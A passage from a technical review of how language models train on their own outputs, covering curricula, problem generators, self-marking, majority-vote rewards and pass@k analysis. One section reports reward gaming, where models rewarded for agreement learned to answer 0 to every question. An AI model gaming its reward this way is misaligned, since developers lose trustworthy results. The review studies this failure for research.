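The same map shows why a curriculum needs moderate gaps between levels. Suppose one round of training on easy problems brings the guaranteed pass rate to 37%. If the pass rate on the next level is half as high, about 18%, a round of training there brings the guaranteed rate to 53%. If it is a tenth as high, 3.7%, the model is below the threshold and the guarantee no longer applies. Very small gaps keep the model above the threshold but serve little purpose, because a curriculum of nearly identical levels hardly differs from a random mixture.

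Liu and colleagues compared curricula that moved up one level per round with training on the same mixture of levels in every round. On the shortest-path task, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when the pass rate on the easiest level was roughly 15% to 40% higher, in relative terms, than on the next one, a much smaller gap than the halving in the example above. The curriculum generally did better than the mixture only once there were 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

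Liu and colleagues then tried curricula of varying strictness on DeepMind Mathematics, which has easy, medium and hard questions. The strictest version used only easy questions in the first round, only medium in the second and only hard in the third. For seven of the ten kinds of exercise they report, the best version was a looser one that drew 73% to 87% of each round's questions from that round's main level. The strictest version was best for only one kind and did worse than the plain mixture for four. The best curriculum beat the mixture by 0.3 to 17 percentage points. These ten probably make curricula look more important than they usually are, because Liu and colleagues left out exercises whose levels differed little in difficulty or whose results hardly changed with the curriculum.

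This kind of curriculum needs problems at every level of difficulty. For sliding-tile puzzles, researchers can generate them by taking random walks backward from the goal. For other domains, they have had to find other sources.

### Generators with a difficulty setting

The closest equivalent to a random walk is a problem generator with a difficulty setting. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) built OPT-star, a collection of such generators, in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*. Its tasks include packing a knapsack, assigning people to roles and scheduling jobs. Each task has a generator, a test of whether a move is allowed and a formula that scores the finished solution. A higher setting adds items, people or jobs, which enlarges the search space without requiring anyone to write new answers.

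One task uses polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, as in Tetris. The model has to rotate the pieces and place them on a grid to cover certain target cells. Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 problems in three ways. The table shows pass@8 on separate test problems.

| Test level | Base model | 1,000 at each level, easy to hard | 4,000 at level 1 | 4,000 at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
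| 1 (easiest) | 4.4% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 22.8% | 38.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| 4 (hardest) | 1.2% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Training only on the hardest problems achieved nothing, as expected from the mixed-group arithmetic. Training on the easiest level carried over well to level 2 but progressively less to levels 3 and 4, where the full curriculum did better. The curriculum may have been weak at level 1 because it included fewer level-1 problems, or because the model lost some of that skill during the later stages. Each column comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

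The curriculum also improved the model's answers to separate questions about rotation, reflection and other spatial operations. On the easier questions, pass@8 rose from 32% to 46% with the curriculum, but was 28% after practice on level 1 alone.

A difficulty setting doesn't help if even the lowest level is too hard. Of the models that Astorga and colleagues tried on polyominoes, only Qwen2.5-7B found enough solutions to start learning. At the highest difficulty, the full curriculum still reached only 5.2%.

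Astorga and colleagues prove a limit on how well any solver can do as the search space grows. If N solutions are equally likely to be the best one, and the solver's search has gathered an amount of information I about which it is, then

$$\Pr(\text{success})\le\frac{I+\log 2}{\log N}$$

Squaring the number of candidates, N, doubles log N, so the solver needs roughly twice as much information for the same success rate. It can get this from a longer search or from a heuristic that yields more information per step.

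An exact solver can supply some of that information during training. On knapsack problems that required four choices, a model rewarded only for its final result found the best solution in 2.0% of attempts. When an exact solver ranked the choices at every step, the rate rose to 10.5%. On role assignment, the solver barely changed how often the model found the best solution. Exact solvers also become slow as the search space grows, so they are least practical for the hardest problems.

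### Easier versions of the same question

Most mathematics questions don't come from a generator, but changing a question's format can make it easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) started with questions that Qwen3-4B had failed to answer in 64 attempts and used a language model to rewrite each one in three easier formats.

1. Four options. A question whose answer is 21 might offer 18, 21, 24 and 15.
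2. Ten options.
3. Fill in the blanks. If the answer is 101, the question adds that it looks like "1 _ _".
4. The original question, with no help.

The model has to write out the answer itself, not just an option's letter. Each question starts in the four-option format and moves to the next format once the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts. Training uses GRPO throughout.

With four options, accuracy rose from zero to 33.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so if the model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, about two-thirds of its correct answers would be guesses. Even so, training on correct solutions to the rewritten questions helped with the originals. The model correctly answered 11.1% of the original training questions after one round of fine-tuning on only the four-option format, and 18.9% after one round on only the format with blanks. Some of this may be memory,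 since the model had already trained on the answers to these questions.

The full method, with its step-by-step curriculum, gave the following results. The hard problems are ones that Qwen3-4B did not solve in any of 64 attempts, and "other tests" is the average of five benchmarks.

| Training | Hard problems, Qwen3-4B | Hard problems, Llama-3.2-3B | Other tests, Qwen3-4B | Other tests, Llama-3.2-3B |
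|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.1% | 15.9% |
| GRPO on the original questions | 6.4% | 0% | 39.4% | 11.3% |
| Easier formats, then the originals | 10.1% | 8.6% | 47.1% | 19.6% |

Llama learned nothing useful from the original questions, and its scores on the other tests fell. Qwen improved on the hard problems even without the easier formats, possibly because it occasionally solved one. Chen and colleagues also note that Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards are uninformative.

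The gains on other tests were uneven. Qwen rose from 46.9% to 51.7% on AIME 2024 but fell slightly on AIME 2025, and Llama barely changed on either. Both models gained most on GPQA, a science test normally given with four options per question. Before training, both had scored below the 25% expected from guessing. If Chen and colleagues used the four-option version, practice with that format could explain part of the improvement.

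The base model scored 15.7% on a set of olympiad problems. In a simpler test without the curriculum, fine-tuning on only one easier format, either four-option questions or fill-in-the-blank questions, hardly changed that score, but fine-tuning on both raised it to 18.4%. The full method's progress levelled off when it used a fixed mixture of all four formats, but continued with the curriculum.

The supply of good questions was a bigger limitation. Of the 8,922 questions that Qwen had never answered correctly, about 3,000 were incomplete or unanswerable, according to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Some referred to missing figures. Of the rest, Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the answer key. This filter removes questions with wrong answer keys, but it also removes sound questions that GPT-5.4 can't solve, which may be the hardest. The method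 also needs a short answer that can appear among options or with some of its digits hidden, so it doesn't extend easily to proofs.

### Variants of one hard theorem

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, generates easier variants of the problem it has to solve. It works in Lean and combines a 3-billion-parameter network with an AlphaZero-style search (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It runs the bootstrapping loop twice, first on a huge general collection of problems and then on the variants.

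For the general stage, a language model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing several versions of each, or about 80 million statements. Mistranslations are still useful, because AlphaProof tries to both prove and disprove statements, and Lean can check either result. AlphaProof also adjusts how much computing each statement gets. By the end of this stage, it had proved or disproved most of the collection.

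If a search fails on a new theorem, AlphaProof can start its second stage, in which it generates variants of the theorem, such as simplified or more general versions, and trains its network on those it manages to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then tries the original theorem again with a policy adapted to that kind of problem. It can generate millions of variants for the hardest theorems.

The table shows the share of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, that AlphaProof solved. The IMO set leaves out geometry. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

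| Method and computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many problems that a 12-hour search had not. But 50 days of computing is a hundred times as much as 12 hours, so the table doesn't show how many problems a search would have solved with the same computing time.

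At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. People had first translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

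The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It also did worse in combinatorics on past IMO problems. With training on variants, it solved 75.7% of those in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The quality and number of variants also affect the results. Hubert and colleagues note that contest problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones, which variants of a known statement may not supply.

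### Practice problems written by models

A model can also write its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model proposes programming tasks and solves them, with no human-written examples. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a short program with an input for it. A computer runs the program, checks that it is safe and always gives the same output, and records that output. The system uses the program, input and output to make three types of task: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples.

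Model-written problems are often too easy or too hard to be worth practising, even when running the code provides a reliable answer. In *SwS* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model wrote competition-style problems aimed at the weaknesses of four smaller models. Only about 35% of these had pass rates between 25% and 75%. The two largest groups were problems that a model always solved and problems that it never solved. Both kinds are useless for training with GRPO.

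Developers can reward a problem-writing model for getting the difficulty right. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses a reward that is highest when the solver's success rate is close to a chosen target. Its specialised generator also produced a higher share of valid problems, 95.6% compared with 89.1% for the model it was based on. But a problem counted as valid only if a much larger model could solve it, so training a generator to maximise validity would not reward sound problems that were too hard for the larger model.

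Practice problems with a suitable pass rate may not help a model solve the problems a developer cares about. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) directly reward practice that does help. Their system, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, one as teacher and one as student.

1. The teacher writes practice problems with answers.
2. The student trains on them.
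3. The program tests the student on some of the hard target problems.
4. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on that test.

Sundaram and colleagues chose target problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They found that the teacher could write useful practice for problems it couldn't solve itself. Rewarding real progress also worked better than earlier schemes, which rewarded indirect signs of a good problem and often became unstable or ended up producing very similar problems. Clear, well-structured questions mattered more than correct answers, although errors can build up when a model keeps training on unchecked answers.

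SOAR takes a lot of compute because the teacher gets a reward only after a student has trained on its problems. It still needs correct answers to the target problems to measure progress. Its gains so far seem modest. Chen and colleagues report that SOAR and another earlier method made 1% to 4% of the hard problems in their training sets solvable, compared with up to 18.9% for easier formats. The methods used different problems and models, so the comparison is rough.

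*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses a test that takes less compute because it doesn't train the student each time. A teacher model breaks a hard problem into easier, self-contained ones and writes a solution to each. The program shows these to a student as worked examples and checks whether the student then does better on the original problem. If not, the teacher tries a different breakdown. The system discards any problem that none of its teachers can solve, so it can help a weaker model catch up with the teachers but can't supply practice for problems beyond their ability.

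### What more computing power buys

With enough computing power, a developer can wait for rare successes, generate more problems or run the loop for longer. AlphaProof's general stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Training on variants of a single problem takes 500 TPU-days, so doing this for 160 problems would use as much computing as the general stage. The IMO score rose by 25 percentage points as computing per problem grew 360,000-fold, from two TPU-minutes of search to 500 TPU-days of training. This is about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in computing.

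For language models, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as the amount of training compute C increased:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Doubling the compute from there raises the pass rate to 47%, a second doubling raises it to 52%, and a third to 56%. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and raises the pass rate by less.

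According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover this work, the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Model size made the biggest difference. A much larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger starting model already solves more problems, so it should also learn faster. The comparison doesn't include the extra resources needed to build the larger model.

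Other researchers have fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute, on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve on Qwen3-14B in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the curves were often almost identical, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

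One run used 48,000 mathematics problems and mostly followed the straight line. Another, which added 5,000 programming problems, began to level off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both curves predicted mathematics scores and overall averages fairly well, but they were less reliable for programming and planning. Doubling the compute is also a limited test, because two curves that agree over the range of the data can give very different predictions for ten or a hundred times as much compute.

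Both runs used fixed sets of problems. By step 350, the model had practised each problem three to four times on average. As its pass rates rise on a fixed set, fewer groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. A shortage of suitable problems could therefore explain some of the levelling off, although the mathematics run had not yet levelled off under similar conditions. A run that added harder problems as the model improved would show whether the model or the problem set limits further improvement.

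## What happens when the model marks its own answers

A proof checker, or a comparison with the finished puzzle, accepts almost no wrong answers, but most questions have no such test. A developer without a test or a human-written answer key can let the model supply its own labels. The program either treats the model's answers as correct or has the model judge them.

When the model marks its own answers, nothing outside the loop corrects its mistakes. If it marks a wrong answer as right, the next version trains on that answer, becomes a little more likely to make the same mistake, and then marks the next round's answers. The puzzle program's solutions grew longer through similar feedback, but they all still reached the goal.

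### Adding longer numbers with no checker

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model can get this way. They trained a small transformer (the kind of neural network that language models use) with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. They then repeated three steps.

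1. The model answers 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than any it has trained on.
2. The program adds these sums to the training data with the model's answers as labels, right or wrong.
3. The model trains for another 1,500 steps. Half of the examples come from the newest sums and half from earlier data, including the original correct sums.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though nobody had given it a correct sum with more than 16 digits. If accuracy had fallen by 1% with each of the 84 extra digits, it would have ended at 43%, so the model must have made very few errors or carried only some of them into later training.

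The order of the digits mattered. Lee and colleagues wrote every number backwards, so 85513 + 68719 = 154232 became 31558 + 91786 = 232451. Each digit of the answer then depends only on one digit from each number and a carry, however long the sum is. In the usual order, the model has to write the leading digit first, which a carry from the far end can change. When they started with ten-digit sums in the usual order, the same loop collapsed within ten rounds.

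It also failed on multiplication and mazes. The model trained on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, with the intermediate steps written out. After seven rounds of the loop, it got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit multiplications right. In the mazes, the model had to write out the shortest route between two of 30 points. It had trained on correct routes of up to nine steps, and its accuracy collapsed as the routes got longer.

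### How errors build up

Lee and colleagues call this failure an error avalanche. Wrong labels at one length lower the model's accuracy at the next, which produces more wrong labels. To find out how many errors trigger an avalanche, they put wrong answers into the training data for reversed addition after round 5 or round 20, and ran the loop for five more rounds. Accuracy held until errors passed a certain level, then crashed. It took more errors to cause the crash at round 20 than at round 5.

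Errors like the model's own, such as missing digits and digits that were off by one, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. In one test, the model tolerated random numbers in place of 80% of the labels at the newest length. Random errors are probably less harmful because they contain no pattern for the model to learn, whereas it can learn to drop digits from examples that consistently do so.

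The model's accuracy on sums it had labelled wrongly fell in later rounds of training, although it often still did well on longer sums. Models that started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse when they trained on more of their own answers.

With a reliable checker, a curriculum that advances too fast mostly wastes attempts. When the model supplies its own labels, the failed attempts also enter the training data. Going straight from five-digit to six-digit multiplication worked badly, so Lee and colleagues added one digit to one of the two numbers at a time. The safe step size grew as training went on. They reached ten-digit by ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by filtering the model's answers and taking larger steps when the model could handle them. But they chose those steps using the model's true accuracy on test problems, which a developer without correct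 answers wouldn't know.

### Filtering without an answer key

Lee and colleagues rescued the failing tasks with two filters that need no correct answers.

When a model gets an unusually long problem wrong, its answer is often too short because it has left out digits or steps. Length filtering therefore discards any answer that is shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a set amount.

Majority voting compares the answers of several models trained from different random starting points. For multiplication, the program kept an answer only if at least four of five models gave it. This filters out many errors because wrong answers usually differ from model to model. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. However, most problems drop out. If the five models were equally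 accurate and made independent errors, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems.

| Task | Correct examples | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | Up to 16 digits | Near-perfect to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | Collapses within 10 rounds | Over 98% correct to 70 digits (length) |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% correct at 6 × 6 | Near-perfect to 9 × 9 (length and vote) |
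| Mazes | Up to 9 steps | Collapses | Works to 30 steps (vote) |

Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. When all five trained on the same self-labelled set, they did worse on larger multiplications than models that each produced their own data.

### When agreement becomes the reward

Developers of large language models usually hold the vote among many attempts by one model, since training five models is expensive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used such a vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each mathematics problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

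On two of three training sets, letting the model mark its own answers worked about as well as training with the true answers, as measured on separate contest problems. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level eventually reached with true answers, then collapsed. Agreement between the model's attempts jumped at the same time, because the model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every question.

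*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model, which correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for a question about the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly during training and then fell to zero.

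Lee and colleagues used voting only to decide which answers to keep, and did not reward any model for agreeing with the others. When training rewards agreement directly, the easiest way for a model to score well is to give the same answer regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, which a developer can detect using a small set of problems with known correct answers. Newer methods discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear, but as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

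### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human-written questions too. Their system makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. If a share p̂ of the answers match it, the Challenger's reward is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

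less a penalty for repetitive questions. This is highest when half of the answers match. The Solver then trains with GRPO on questions where between three and seven of the ten do.

With an answer key, a pass rate of 50% means a problem is at the edge of the model's ability. When the model marks its own answers, that rate also means half of the Solver's answers contradict the label, so the questions that look most useful also have doubtful labels. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A separate check of four rounds against Google's Gemini gave lower figures.

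| Round | Correct labels | Average score on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.6% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% |

This 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Training on human-written questions with correct answers gave only slightly higher scores. Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after one round, when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, so label accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated material also reduces the variety of a model's output. When a single model played both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start and its score peaked after the first round.

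Label accuracy also fell in *AERO* (2026), whose questions get harder over time, as R-Zero's do. By the fifth round, only 35% of its majority-vote labels were correct. By contrast, labels in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) became more accurate over three rounds even as the problems got harder. That method also uses some correctly labelled problems, which provide a reference outside the model's own answers.

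### The gap between solving and checking

Self-marking can help only if a model's judgement separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

J(f) is the average accuracy of model f, and J(f_g) is its accuracy after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted its answers. In self-marking, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts and accepts 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 28 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 61% correct, so the gap between J(f_g) and J(f) is 21 percentage points. If the model accepted half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the accepted answers would still be 40% correct and the gap would be zero.

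If training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully, the next model's accuracy rises by about the size of the gap. It can rise further for unrelated reasons. In one experiment, part of the improvement came from the model learning the required answer format.

The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but the model still has to be able to carry out the check, and even on small 4×4 grids only the largest models benefited. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points, while the gap for the smaller Qwen-2 models was about zero.

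On school-level word problems, repeating the process reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues also paired different models as solver and verifier. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger solver, whose mistakes were harder to detect. This helps explain why self-marking stalls, since training removes only the mistakes that a model can recognise.

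### Knights and Knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) directly compares self-marking with marking against the true answers. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would make Bob a knave. Bob must therefore be a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, so a puzzle with eight people has 256.

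In the basic method, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. The program labels a solution as good if at least 60% of the judgements are favourable, labels it as bad if at least 60% are unfavourable, and discards it otherwise. Training then makes good solutions more likely relative to bad ones. For comparison, Qi and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with the true answers.

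The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. "Small" puzzles have two or three people and "medium" ones have four or five. Training used only small puzzles unless noted otherwise in the table.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own judgement, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
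| Own judgement, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own judgement, small then medium | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, small then medium | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |
| Own judgement on small, true answers on medium | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |

Self-marking doubled accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people, which were larger than any in training. But true answers helped more, and their overall advantage grew from about 6 points after one round to 8.5 after two. The last row suggests that true answers matter most on medium puzzles. Using the model's own judgement on small puzzles and true answers on medium ones worked as well as using true answers throughout, while the reverse order reached only 48.0%. Most of the improvement was in reliability, since pass@32 barely moved over three rounds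 of self-marking, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the results with true answers, using a method in which the model criticises a solution, rewrites it and judges it again. Each training example pairs a rejected version with the accepted version that replaced it. This raised the model's accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with true answers. On puzzles with six to eight people, it scored 27.5%, compared with 27.0% with true answers. A second round with true answers might reopen the gap, as it did for the 4B model.

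Revision needs a capable model because it can also spoil correct solutions. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong ones but broke 12 right ones. The method reached 42.2% with the 4B model and brought no improvement with a 1B model. Results also vary between model families. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-marking raised accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4%, while marking against the true answers raised it to 30.6%.

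### Checkers that can be fooled

An outside checker can make the same kind of mistake. In Lee and colleagues' maze experiments, a checker that tested whether every step followed a real link between two points worked much better than one that tested only whether the route ended in the right place, because a route with impossible steps can still end there. An answer key also accepts lucky guesses, as happened with STaR. To catch them, the method in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a separately trained classifier to judge the reasoning.

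Even a small error rate matters on hard problems, where wrong attempts greatly outnumber right ones. Let p be the pass rate, a the share of right solutions that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{b(1-p)}{b(1-p)+ap}$$

The table assumes that the checker accepts every right solution.

| True pass rate | Wrong among accepted, b = 1% | Wrong among accepted, b = 10% |
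|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore fill the training data with errors as the loop moves on to harder ones.

When there is no answer key, language models often check the answers, and their error rates can be far above 1%. Qi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles. It accepted 47, of which 21 (45%) were wrong. After one round of self-marking, it accepted 40, of which nine were wrong. The model's pass rate on the largest puzzles was 10.3%. If it accepted right and wrong solutions to those puzzles at the same rates as before self-marking, about 88% of the solutions it accepted would be wrong. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was a better judge, but 10% to 22% of the solutions it accepted were wrong, depending on how the researchers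 worded its instructions.

These error rates can also rise during training, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts by chance earns a reward and can become common in later rounds.

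## Whether training reaches problems the starting model could not solve

Even with a perfect checker, the loop might only turn rare successes into common ones. Many researchers think reinforcement learning only helps language models in this way, by selecting among solutions the base model could already produce. Others think it can also add abilities the base model lacked. Researchers usually test this by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. If the base model catches up, training has mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, but if the trained model stays ahead even after hundreds of attempts, training seems to have added abilities.

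### Why base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test on models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about images gave similar results. In one training run, the average pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

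Training can help a model solve more problems when it gets one attempt at each, but fewer when it gets many, if it improves on some problems and declines on others. Suppose a base model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at half the problems in a set and on 1% of its attempts at the other half. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
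| pass@1 | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| pass@16 | 57% | 51% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the decline on rarely solved problems. GRPO seldom learns from these problems because few groups of attempts contain a success. Updates from easier problems make the model's output less varied, so a rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it. Zhou tested a remedy that applies GRPO only to problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it penalises the model for drifting from the base model. Models trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO, both when given one attempt and when given many. At least some of the loss is therefore avoidable, although the remedy only preserves solutions that the base model already had.

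Yue and colleagues also looked for signs that the trained model's solutions came from the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own most typical answers. This measurement covered only two problems.

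Their most useful comparison was with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. This shows that the test can detect a wider range of solvable problems, so the lack of such a result after reinforcement learning is more informative.

Two other results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its average pass rate on them was already 23.5%, so they were not hard for it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used no training. Its method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and favours versions to which the base model assigns high probability.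 On mathematics problems, this nearly matched the single-attempt accuracy of a model trained with GRPO.

### Does longer training help?

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. It reports new patterns of reasoning after long training, but also some loss in pass@k, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments missed such patterns because they used a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the models had explored enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that *ProRL*'s gains came on tasks the base model did badly on, namely puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. These are quite different from the mathematics benchmarks on which base models catch up.

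The evidence on training length is mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. So the range of problems the model could solve grew early on, and further training only made it more reliable. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training went on. The runs differed in model size, data and much else, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

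An average can also hide gains, since a model's pass@256 falls if it learns to solve ten new problems but loses twenty old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracked only problems that the base model had failed to solve, and found that some became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts also raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

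The base model may already have been able to solve some of those problems, since a model can fail hundreds of times in a row on a problem it occasionally solves. A fair comparison gives the base model a fresh set of attempts.

### When many attempts yield lucky answers

A model can also reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A language model doesn't guess this blindly, but a comparison at 1,024 attempts can still count lucky guesses as solved problems.

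Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme example. On a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, the base model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts. They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves with a pass rate of at least τ, which they call Cover@τ. Writing this share as C(τ), they show that

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,C(\tau)\,d\tau$$

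Pass@k is thus a weighted average of C(τ) over all thresholds. When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. When k is 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the measure mostly reflects problems the model almost never solves.

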